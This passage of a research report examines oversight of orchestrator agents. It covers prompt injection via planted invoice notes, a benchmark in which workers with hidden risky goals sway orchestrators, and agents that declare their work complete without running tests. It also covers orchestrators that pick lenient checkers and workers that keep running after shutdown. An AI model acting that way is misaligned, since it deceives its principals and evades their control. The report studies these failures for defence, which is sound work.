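Language models are especially easy to confuse in this way because, according to Reid and colleagues, their training does not generally teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case similar to that of the invoice company. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance worker without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance worker has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the agent that called it, but cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

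A commercial product has had a similar weakness. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had found a way to attack Now Assist, an AI platform from the business software company ServiceNow. The default settings let agents discover and recruit one another, so an attacker could use planted text to make them copy sensitive data, change records or gain greater privileges. AppOmni's Aaron Costello said the default settings were working as intended, which suggests that searching for software faults would not have found the weakness.

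At the invoice company, the orchestrator cannot edit supplier records, but the records worker can. The orchestrator might innocently pass along the change because nobody has told it that new bank accounts need the finance officer's approval. In a deliberate attack, a thief writes the note because the thief can reach the records worker only through the orchestrator. The supplier database then lists the edit under the records worker, which has permission to make it. If several agents share one login, the database may not show which one made the change. The best clue is an action that the requesting agent could not have performed itself, on a matter the principal never mentioned.

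### The orchestrator chooses which reports count

When workers disagree, the orchestrator decides whom to believe and writes the summary that the principal reads. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark for testing what influences that decision. In each task, the orchestrator cannot change files itself and must work through four workers. One has a hidden risky goal, such as carrying out an attack planted in a web page, while the other three serve the user. In most tasks, each worker has a label giving its model, its level of capability or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. Some of these labels are false.

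The researchers created 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios and ran them on 16 systems, which combined eight orchestrator models with three kinds of agent software. This produced 27,826 valid runs. A language model graded the runs, and its grades agreed fairly well with experts' grades on a sample of 96.

When another worker contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky worker's advice or let it carry out the work 72.0% of the time on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across the systems. The risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 runs, or about 3% of the total. The 72.0% average covers only cases in which a contradiction reached the orchestrator, and often none did. When the orchestrator could consult as few workers as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence about any worker's report. Making it consult all four workers reduced this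 to 48.8%.

Labels had a large effect on which workers the orchestrator consulted. With true family labels, it obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks, compared with 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The effect on the final action was smaller. The risky response determined that action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the examples Mao and colleagues print, the workers also run on a different set of models when the labels are reversed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

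The orchestrator often had a good report available but did not follow it. When it consulted all four workers and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on difficult science questions that found a smaller gap. At least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time, but the orchestrated answer was right only 87.4% of the time.

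An orchestrator can judge reports badly and still produce a good final result. Among the eight orchestrators that Mao and colleagues tested with the OpenCode software, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 left the least harm behind, so a company that looked only at how jobs end would have rated them the safest. Yet they sided with the contradicted worker in 92% and 100% of the relevant cases, respectively.

Some reports never reach the orchestrator. It could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks under the program OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the program had started every worker requested. A reviewer who sees only the final summary can't tell whether the program dropped a warning or the orchestrator left it out.

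The orchestrator may also have sent the task to the wrong worker. Chen and colleagues observe that a misrouted task still produces a plausible-looking response, but they offer this as motivation for their work and do not measure how often it happens. They do test how misrouting can arise. A router that followed keywords and flags handled all 16 cases correctly when those signals matched the task, but none of the 10 cases where the signals were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the task descriptions, got all 26 right. The test was small and easy, so it mainly shows that a system should not route work by surface features alone.

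Chen and colleagues also planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps. Claude recovered from every tool failure by doing the calculation itself, but from only 30% of ambiguous instructions. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting outputs or a step taken too early, and trying again reproduced the error. In a separate run, a version that received the correct earlier value repaired 67% of the four kinds of fault other than tool failure, compared with 8% for a version without it. One model played every part, so this was not a true multi-agent system, but the results suggest that an agent has trouble recognising a plausible but wrong result unless it has something independent to compare it with.

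Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice system had asked the reading worker to check the packaging supplier's invoice again, and the worker had replied with the same figures and a warning that the email address in the note didn't match the supplier's usual one. The orchestrator might drop the warning because the payments worker needs only figures, or because it wants the finance officer to release the money. Either way, the officer reads that one supplier record was updated. The company can find the omission by comparing the reading worker's history with the final report, but only if it keeps the worker's original reply as well as the orchestrator's summary.

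### Finished work passes for checked work

When an orchestrator has a result checked, it usually chooses the checker and writes the question. It may even ask a worker to check its own work. Mao and colleagues found self-verification in 3,712 runs, about 13% of the total. A different worker may not be independent either. The risky response remained the preferred one in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from the same model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models that may explain this. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two agents may therefore be much less reassuring than agreement between two people who worked separately.

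A check can also come too late. In one TrustFork run, a user wanted to free disk space, and a worker ran a cleaning tool that deleted every cache directory. Another worker checked the result only after the deletion, and the system still recorded the task as a success. When all four workers had reported and contradicting evidence had arrived, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. If a log shows only that a check took place, someone reading it could not tell whether the check came before or after the first action.

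Often the system accepts a worker's claim that the work is finished without checking it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* gives example code for deciding when a coding task is done. The worker's output must contain the word "COMPLETE", no tasks may remain open, and the declaration must have held for at least two rounds. Another program then accepts that the software passed its tests if the worker's message includes the words "tests: pass". Nothing in this sequence runs a test, so the worker's statement about its own work appears verified when it isn't.

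The same work by Romanchuk and Bondar describes what people find when they investigate a failure in such a system. The reviewer who approved the change relied on the automated checks, the checks relied on a status that the agent reported, and the orchestrator confirmed only that the procedure had ended. They define a responsibility vacuum as a case where a decision took effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They argue that this happens when agents produce decisions far faster than a person can properly verify them. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this occurs.

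The invoice company example suggests that an unmonitored orchestrator could create the same problem at low volume. One finance officer can easily check twelve invoices a week, so G is below H. But capacity, as Romanchuk and Bondar define it, also requires access to the original material. If the officer receives only the orchestrator's report, she has the authority to release the money but no way to understand the decision behind it. If she can open the invoices, she has the capacity, but the report gives her no reason to open them.

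An orchestrator might mistakenly take the records worker's "done" as confirmation that the new account is correct. It could also deliberately pick a checker or a question that it expects to produce approval. The finance officer's approval looks the same in the audit log whether she studied the invoice or glanced at the report. An investigator therefore needs evidence from the check itself, such as test output or a record of a phone call to the supplier, and not just an agent's statement that the check happened.

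### Workers outlive their orchestrator

Stopping the orchestrator does not necessarily stop the job. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which an orchestrator can start new workers. If the orchestrator is shut down but the signal does not reach those workers, they may continue without anyone seeing or governing them. They may also keep their access. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the example of a worker that still holds a valid access token after the user cancels the task.

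A token with an expiry date removes only part of the risk, because it can easily outlast the reason for issuing it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) makes the general point that a credential can remain valid after upstream conditions have changed, and its validity does not show that an action is still appropriate. The time limit also does not account for how the work has developed since the token was issued, and a tool call that made sense as the first step of a job may make no sense as the fiftieth.

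Suppose the real packaging supplier phones the invoice company on Thursday to say it has not changed banks. At the finance officer's request, an engineer stops the orchestrator. The payments worker already has its list of twelve amounts, so it keeps preparing transfers to the accounts on file, including the false one. The orchestrator would have told the records worker to restore the old account number, but now it can't. The money stays in the company's account only because the finance officer still has to release the transfers.

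A crash can cause similar trouble. If the orchestrator fails halfway through and the company restarts it, it may make a new plan and send out a second list while the first payments worker is still working through the first list. The officer could then find two sets of transfers waiting. An orchestrator, or someone who has taken control of it, could also deliberately start workers meant to continue after a shutdown.

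This failure leaves the clearest evidence of the six, because the workers' actions are timestamped after the orchestrator stopped. An engineer must look for those actions in records that do not depend on the orchestrator, such as the banking software's own log. If the company sees the workers' activity only through the orchestrator, the record ends when the orchestrator stops, and the job appears to have stopped too.

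### Would watching every tool call be enough?

Anthropic's experience gives some support to the view that guarding the workers' tools is enough. The company argues that blocking the action is the right defence whether the agent made a mistake, was hijacked or was pursuing a goal of its own. For example, an agent might read a file containing an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address, and try to follow it. The monitor can block the attempt without seeing the file, because the user never asked for anything like that.

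In Anthropic's tests, a version of its classifier that saw only tool calls missed the smallest share of dangerous actions. But it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the company chose a version that sees the user's messages as well. Tool calls alone are therefore enough to identify actions that would be wrong whoever ordered them, but whether an agent should change a supplier's account number depends on whether the supplier has moved banks or a thief wrote the note.

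| Failure | Does watching every worker's tool calls catch it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong instruction looks authorised | Only if the action would be wrong whatever the reason for it |
| Harmful work arrives in harmless parts | Only if one part is harmful by itself or the monitor connects calls by different workers |
| A worker lends its permissions | Yes, if a fixed rule forbids the action for this job; otherwise, probably not |
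| The orchestrator chooses which reports count | No, because choosing and summarising reports need no worker's tool call |
| Finished work passes for checked work | No, although the calls may show that nobody ran a required test |
| Workers outlive their orchestrator | Yes, if the monitor knows that the job should have stopped |

A monitor that also checks delegation, as Claude Code's does, is much more likely to catch a wrong instruction from the orchestrator. But a company that adds this check is now monitoring its orchestrator, so the check's success would not be evidence that monitoring the workers alone is enough.

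Watching tool calls is still a sensible place to start, especially for actions that are rare and costly. The invoice company might change only a few bank accounts a month, so it could hold each change until someone phones the supplier. This would stop the false account without anyone reading the orchestrator's plan. Holding every payment would be much harder to justify, because most are routine.

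Even monitoring every tool would not cover the transfer, which the finance officer makes herself on Friday after reading the orchestrator's report. If the report leaves out a warning, no agent makes a forbidden tool call when she moves the money, so the monitor has nothing to block.

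## How often failures start with the orchestrator

Published estimates of the share of failures that start with the orchestrator range from 18% to 79%. The estimates vary partly because the systems differ and partly because of how researchers decide which agent to blame.

### Four counts that disagree

The highest estimates come from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the ICML paper *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. They built four systems, for research reports, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. People read the failed runs and attributed planning and routing errors to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to the workers. On average, they attributed 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator. The share was highest in the retrieval system, at 79.0%, because the orchestrator often could not reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. It was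 lowest in the web-browsing system, at 63.8%, where workers ran into broken image links and unexpected pages.

Zhu and colleagues don't say alongside these figures how many failures they cover or how well the labellers agreed, so it is hard to say how precise they are. They also suggest why the orchestrator's share may look too high. A good orchestrator often notices a worker's error and rearranges the remaining work, but each repair gives it more to keep track of, and it may later lose its place, repeat steps or stop too early. Labellers then attribute the failure to the orchestrator, even though a worker's error started it.

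*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure, with orchestrators and planners causing 18–29% of failures. Components that deal with the outside world, such as web browsers and code editors, caused about half or more. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts the researchers treated as separate components.

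The timing of the errors still suggests that planning is a weak spot. In Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the fatal errors clustered in the early steps. Chen and colleagues connect this pattern with the first planning and routing decisions. In Captain-Agent, however, the fatal errors were spread across the run.

Magentic-One allows a closer comparison, because Zhu and colleagues based their coding system on it. If their 67.7% is a simple average of the four systems, the orchestrator's share in the coding system must have been about 64%, more than twice the highest share in TraceElephant. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) also labelled failed runs of Magentic-One in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and blamed the web-browsing worker most often. So similar designs produced opposite results. Chen and colleagues ran the official software while Zhu and colleagues built their own version,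 and the mix of tasks may have differed. Having only two labels probably matters too. If a worker runs a useless search after a vague assignment, the labeller must call it either a tool error or a planning error, and both are defensible.

The fourth count is about plans more than orchestrators. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, ran 673 multiple-choice questions through a fixed chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak calls the planner's error rate "the strongest predictor of pipeline failure", but does not report testing it against other predictors. On exam-style questions, the planner's first answer was wrong 40.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 7.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

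His rule for assigning blame favours that conclusion. When all three agents get a question wrong, he blames the planner, so a question too hard for any of the models counts as a planning failure. His planner also never chooses workers or divides up a job, which is most of what an orchestrator does.

Barrak's figures are more encouraging about later checks. With GPT-4o as planner on the exam-style questions, the first answer was wrong in 213 of 526 runs, but his accuracy figures imply that the final answer was wrong in only 84. So the executor and critic must have corrected at least 129 of the wrong first answers, or about 60%. Both could see the original question, whereas most workers see only their own part of a job.

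| Study | Failures labelled | Who takes the blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Number not given | The orchestrator for planning or routing errors, a worker for tool errors | Orchestrator 67.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | The component acting when failure became inevitable | Orchestrator or planner 18–29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | The agent that made the earliest decisive error | In Magentic-One, most often the web-browsing worker |
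| Barrak | All wrong answers to 673 questions, over eight combinations of models | The earliest stage whose mistake nobody corrected | Mostly the planner |

TraceElephant deserves the most weight of the four because it states its rule, its sample size and how well its labellers agreed. For systems like those it covers, the better-supported estimate is between a fifth and a third. The 67.7% figure suggests that the share can be much higher in other systems. The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so a current system could differ from all of them.

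In another experiment, which didn't require assigning blame for failures, Zhu and colleagues kept the workers on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and changed only the orchestrator's model. The success rate on 679 tasks ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows how much depends on the orchestrator, though it doesn't measure how many failures start there. The results also weaken the argument that an orchestrator running on an impressive model can go unmonitored. GPT-5 completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and its rate of correct steps rose from 25% to 30% when the researchers reduced its reasoning. They think long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports.

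### How researchers assign blame

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang and colleagues. Take a failed run, τ, and write Z(τ) = 1 for failure and 0 for success. Now replace what agent i did at step t with a correct action, leave everything before it alone, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ′. The original action was a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

which means that correcting this one action would have saved the run. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest takes the blame.

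Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, the run was still recoverable until that agent missed it, so they attribute the failure to that agent.

The two rules can place the blame for the same failure on different agents. Suppose the reading worker at the invoice company misreads €1,200 as €12,000, and the orchestrator, whose job includes comparing each amount with the supplier's earlier invoices, passes the figure on. The reading worker is to blame under Zhang and colleagues' rule because it made the first decisive error, but the orchestrator is to blame under Chen and colleagues' rule because it missed the chance to recover. Chen and colleagues' rule is therefore stricter on orchestrators that are supposed to check results. Yet they attributed a far smaller share of failures to orchestrators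 than Zhu and colleagues did, so the choice of rule alone cannot explain the gap.

Both definitions depend on what would have happened in a different run, and researchers rarely carry out that run. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, a language model reads the log and estimates which correction would have made the run succeed. People also find this hard to judge. The three experts who labelled the 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues spent 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. TraceElephant's labellers agreed fairly well before discussing their answers, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

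Early automated methods were not very accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search failure logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for identifying the step where the error occurred, with 14.2% accuracy. Random guessing would have named the right agent in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the set of logs. Accuracy in identifying the step fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

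These methods are more useful for finding patterns than for investigating one incident. On the Magentic-One logs, all three attributed the most failures to the same agent as the human experts did, despite many errors on individual runs. A company could therefore use such a tool to decide which agent to examine first, but should not rely on its result for a particular payment.

Later work has improved the results, partly through better records. Chen and colleagues gave a model tools for searching the log and let it see each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The model named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the suspected step with a corrected input and watching the next three steps raised accuracy to 66.7% for agents and 33.3% for steps.

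Early errors were still the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the method identified the right step for 52% of errors in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third. A bad first plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, so automated failure attribution probably misses many of the mistakes that matter most when judging an orchestrator.

Newer models do even better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on logs from the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of the shorter logs and 82.1% of the longer ones. The best scores for naming the right step were 52.4% on the shorter logs and 39.3% on the longer ones, from two other models. The percentages imply that the longer set had only about 28 logs, so one log changes the result by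 more than three points.

Some of the remaining errors may occur because a model's answer doesn't reflect information present in its internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models, and it often identified the failing step when the model's own answer was wrong. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. A company can use this technique only with models whose activations it can access.

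### Can one failure have several causes?

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that it is a mistake to look for a single cause of a failure. Whether a step was wrong depends on what the person reading the log thinks the system should have done. If one expert would have searched the web first and another would have written code first, they will blame different steps in the same log, and both can give good reasons. A benchmark with a single correct answer then marks one of these reasonable judgements as an error.

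To test this, the researchers asked three experts to read 289 failed runs independently and flag every step that contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the flagged steps, and 56.1% were flagged by just one expert. When the researchers asked models to rank suspect steps instead of giving a single answer, the rankings matched the experts' much better than random ones did. Combining models from different companies improved the match further.

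The experiment shows how much experts disagree, but not that every minority opinion is valid. When only one person flags a step, that person may have made a careless mistake, or the other two may have overlooked a real problem. Still, the steps that everyone flags are the best ones to fix first, and disagreement often means that nobody specified how the job should be done.

Other researchers have relaxed, to different degrees, the assumption that each failure has a single culprit. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several corrections might each have saved a run, but still treats the earliest as the right answer. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents per failure. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates failures of the plan, the handoff, the execution and the verification, which would help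 with the vague search assignment that two labels handle badly. Reid and colleagues go furthest, describing failures with no decisive step, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Better logs cannot identify a culprit in those cases, and the failure can only be attributed to the whole group of agents.

If several agents share responsibility for many failures, a figure such as "the orchestrator causes 40% of failures" partly reflects the rule used to assign blame. The figure can still help a company plan its monitoring, as long as the plan does not depend on the exact number.

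### What a worker-only monitor would catch

Suppose a company monitors only its workers. The monitor catches 80% of the failures that workers cause. It also catches 10% of those that the orchestrator causes, because a bad instruction occasionally leads to a tool call that looks wrong by itself. These two rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the orchestrator's share affects the result. If s is that share, then

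failures caught = 0.10s + 0.80(1 − s) = 0.80 − 0.70s.

If 67.7% of failures start with the orchestrator, as Zhu and colleagues found, the monitor catches 0.80 − 0.474 = 0.326, or about 33% of all failures. If 40% do, it catches 52%. The table also includes the two ends of the TraceElephant range.

| Orchestrator's share of failures | Caught overall | Orchestrator's share of missed failures |
|---|---|---|
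| 18% | 67% | 50% |
| 29% | 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 52% | 75% |
| 67.7% | 33% | 90% |

Even at the lowest share, the orchestrator causes half of the failures that get through. The monitor catches most of the workers' failures but misses most of the orchestrator's, so a company that studies only the missed incidents will attribute a much larger share of failures to the orchestrator than a company that studies all incidents.

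The share also affects how to spend the next part of the budget. Suppose the company can raise the catch rate either from 80% to 95% for workers or from 10% to 50% for the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's share of failures is 18%, improving the worker monitor catches another 12% of all failures, and improving orchestrator monitoring catches another 7%. At a 40% share, the gains are 9% and 16%. The two options break even when 0.15(1 − s) = 0.40s, where s is the orchestrator's share, which gives about 27%. That is within the TraceElephant range, so the published evidence is not enough to decide between the options for a company with similar costs and catch rates.

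A company can estimate the share of its own failures that start with the orchestrator by having two people label a sample of past failures. The experts who worked for In and colleagues took about 31 minutes to label a long run and 14 to label a short one. At that rate, labelling 50 long runs twice would take roughly 52 hours. If the true share were 40%, the estimate would be within about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell 20% from 60% but not 25% from 30%.

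The calculation leaves out two things that favour monitoring the orchestrator. It gives every failure the same weight, although one payment to a thief may cost more than dozens of late reports. It also treats a monitor on the orchestrator as useful only for the orchestrator's own errors, but that monitor could also catch a worker's mistake, such as the invoice for €12,000, when the result comes back.

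### Mistakes and misconduct

All of these studies count failed tasks, meaning the system gave a wrong answer, failed a software test or did not finish. The tasks were harmless, mostly research questions, web searches and programming problems, and nobody was trying to misuse the agents. A 67.7% share of failures therefore does not mean that orchestrators are responsible for two-thirds of deliberate harm.

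Deliberate harm may not appear in such a count. If the orchestrator at the invoice company pays all twelve invoices on time but sends one payment to a thief's account, a test that checks whether twelve payments went out will record a success. The collections of failed runs would exclude that case, so it would not be counted against the orchestrator.

Attackers can also change the share of failures that start with the orchestrator. Honest mistakes happen wherever the work is difficult, monitored or not, but an attacker who learns that only the workers are monitored has good reason to target the orchestrator. If every attack goes through the orchestrator, s equals 1 and the monitor in the example catches 10% of attacks, however rarely the orchestrator makes honest mistakes. A low share is therefore a poor argument for leaving the orchestrator unprotected against hijacking, though it is a fair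 argument for putting less effort into catching its mistakes.

### Does hiding the orchestrator change its behaviour?

Fukui ran 365 five-agent simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study how agents behave when the workers do not know that an orchestrator exists. Each group had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The hidden orchestrator's edits reached the workers as announcements that team policy had changed. Half of the conditions also gave the agents a long set of ethical instructions.

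In the first part, the groups discussed increasingly coercive demands from an automated housing system. Agents could speak publicly or write a private monologue. Fukui combined the results into what he calls a dissociation index:

index = z(share of private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words),

where z is the number of standard deviations from the average. The name suggests a mental state, but the index only counts words and types of message.

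With the long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than groups with a visible leader (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Groups with a visible leader did not differ clearly from groups without one, so the effect seems to come from hiding the leader rather than from having one. Private monologue made up 43.7% of hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 21.5% for visible leaders and 11.2% for the hidden orchestrators' workers. The gap in private monologue between hidden orchestrators and their workers was 3.56 standard deviations. Those workers also used 0.50 standard deviations more private monologue than agents in leaderless groups.

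The wording of the hidden orchestrator's prompt may explain the largest result. The orchestrator was told that the other members could not directly see its statements, which gave it an obvious reason to write privately, whatever else hiding it might do.

In the second part, the groups reviewed a software specification, and Fukui found no measurable difference between them. Groups of every structure found at least one of the three planted errors in all 125 runs that contained them. He concludes that tests of output can miss changes inside a system. But the task may have been too easy to reveal any harm, or there may have been none. His keyword scoring was also loose. All 60 reviews of a clean specification triggered it at least once, although words specific to the two technical errors appeared much less often in those reviews.

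Other limits make the findings preliminary. Fukui is the sole author, all the main results come from one model, and nobody systematically checked whether the keywords measure what he says they do. He registered his hypotheses publicly on 15 March 2026, after collecting all the data for the first part and while collecting the rest, but before analysing any of it. The registered hypotheses did not include the comparison between orchestrators and their workers.

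The experiment also varied whether workers knew about the orchestrator, not whether anyone monitored it. A company could tell its workers about an orchestrator that nobody monitors, or monitor one that the workers don't know about. To find out whether either arrangement leads to more failures, an experiment would have to vary monitoring separately from the workers' knowledge and use a task hard enough that some groups fail.

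## What happened when executives were exempt from checks

Companies rarely run experiments that monitor some executives and exempt others, so the evidence about exemptions comes mostly from fraud statistics and investigations of failed companies. In the statistics, frauds by senior people cost more and last longer. The investigations show how this can happen, but they leave out exemptions that did no harm, because nobody investigates those.

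### Fraud by rank

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases of people defrauding their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Rank of the main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
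|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* found the same order, with median losses of $60,000 for employees, $150,000 for managers and $600,000 for owners and executives.

In the 2026 figures, an executive's fraud typically costs 9.5 times as much as an employee's, partly because it lasts 2.9 times as long. The rest of the gap comes from larger monthly losses. Dividing median loss by median duration gives about $20,700 a month for executives and $6,250 for employees, a 3.3-fold difference. This split is rough, because a ratio of two medians is not the median monthly loss.

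The figures don't show how much weaker checks and larger budgets each contributed to the longer duration and faster losses. Executives control more money, so they could steal more even if they faced the same checks as everyone else. They may also know more about how to hide theft. They commit different kinds of fraud, too. False financial statements, the costliest kind, appeared in 20% of cases from executive and upper-management departments, compared with 6% of all cases. The median loss from that kind of fraud was $1 million.

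ACFE asked investigators for the main weakness that had allowed each fraud. They named override, which here means getting around an existing control, in 19–20% of cases at every rank. This seems to count against the idea that executives' power to set aside checks explains most of their larger losses, since one might then expect a higher figure for them. But investigators could name only one main weakness, and an executive has no need to override a check that the company never set up. A lack of controls was the most common answer at every rank. For executives, "poor tone at the top" was also among the top three.

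To isolate the effect of an exemption, a study would have to compare executives who control similar sums, only some of whom face a particular check. The closest figures in the 2026 data are for management review, in which managers regularly examine accounts and transactions. Organisations with this control lost a median of $84,000 and caught the fraud in 10 months, compared with $186,000 and 18 months for those without it. But these figures combine all ranks, and organisations that review their accounts probably do other things well too.

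The data also cover only detected frauds. If exempt executives escape detection more often, the real gap could be larger than the table shows.

### Enron's waiver

Enron was an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its code of conduct barred employees from running or investing in businesses that dealt with the company, unless the chairman and chief executive found that this would not harm Enron's interests. In 1999 Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, asked for an exemption to run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. The chairman's office approved both and the board ratified its decisions, so the exemptions followed the company's rules.

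*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined the arrangement on behalf of Enron's board after the losses became public. Winokur had chaired the committee that recommended LJM2, so only Powers and Troubh judged the board's conduct.

The directors had reasons for agreeing. Fastow told them that LJM1 would protect the value of Enron's shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, and that investors wanted him in charge. LJM2 would give Enron another buyer for assets it wanted to sell, and deals would be quick and cheap because Fastow already knew the assets. The investigators accepted that speed and lower costs were legitimate advantages. The danger was that Fastow would be on both sides of each deal. As finance chief, he knew what Enron wanted to sell and how urgently, and as head of the partnerships, he would gain if Enron sold too cheaply.

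The board discussed this conflict openly and relied on a set of substitute controls, which grew over the next 16 months.

| Promised control | Who was to apply it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review and approve every deal | Richard Causey, chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, chief risk officer | Neither had a procedure for finding every deal, and some never reached them |
| Approve every deal | Jeffrey Skilling, president and later chief executive | His signature is missing from many approval sheets |
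| Review the past year's deals | The board's audit committee, later joined by its finance committee | The reviews reportedly took 10 to 15 minutes and did not cover the terms of the deals |
| Review Fastow's earnings from the partnerships | The board's compensation committee | The review apparently never took place |
| Use only negotiators who did not report to Fastow | Enron's management | At least 13 deals with LJM2 broke this rule |

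Several people were supposed to check each deal, but each of them relied on somebody else. Causey saw his job as mainly confirming that the business unit selling the asset had signed off. Skilling said he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed. The board's committees relied on Causey's assurance that the process was working. Much of the system therefore depended on the business units, whose staff Fastow could pressure. Even the approval form came with its boxes already ticked, so signers did not have to fill in the answers themselves.

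Jeff McMahon, Enron's treasurer, described that pressure in notes for a meeting with Skilling in March 2000. He was negotiating against Fastow, who was also his boss, and felt pushed towards a deal he thought was bad for Enron. He believed resisting had cost him part of his bonus. Skilling remembered discussing only pay. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company, and neither man told the board.

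Some of the controls also tested the wrong thing. They were meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price, which makes sense for a real sale. But the most damaging deals were supposed to be hedges, contracts in which an outsider agrees to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. The outsider in these deals was a company that Enron had funded mainly with its own shares, so Enron still carried the risk, and no check on price could have revealed that. The deals let Enron report gains that offset its losses, and in the second half of 2000 they accounted for more than 80% of its reported pre-tax earnings.

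A review of Fastow's earnings would have been a much better test. In May 2000 he told the finance committee that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships and that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18%. In October he showed LJM2's investors a figure of 51%. His tax documents indicate that his capital in the partnerships grew by $15 million in 1999. Several directors had expected him to earn only modest sums, so they could have seen from one tax form that something was wrong. Some witnesses thought asking for it would have been intrusive. Powers and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that the board's own procedures required the review.

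A late warning also failed. In August 2001 an employee, Sherron Watkins, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay took the letter seriously, but the company hired Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the deals, to investigate. Enron and the firm agreed that the firm would not question the accounting or examine individual deals in detail. The firm interviewed mostly senior people, many with a stake in the outcome, and found no need for a wider investigation.

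Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. The investigators believed that the hedging deals inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year. They were not asked to explain the bankruptcy, and Fastow declined to answer most of their questions.

Refusing the waiver would probably not have prevented all of this. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, ran another partnership called Chewco, and the investigators found no evidence that he had the permission the code required. He and a friend received more than $10 million on an investment of $125,000. The code did not stop Kopper because he concealed his role from the people who could have enforced it. But the waiver gave Fastow the board's approval to do business with Enron on a large scale, which he could not have gotten through concealment. The two investigators who judged the board concluded that a conflict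 needing so many controls should never have been approved. They also thought that more vigilant directors could have prevented the abuses or caught them earlier, even after granting the waiver.

### False entries at WorldCom

Senior finance staff at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, had no waiver but used their positions to override checks that bound everyone else. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, directed the fraud with help from David Myers, the controller, who oversaw the accounts.

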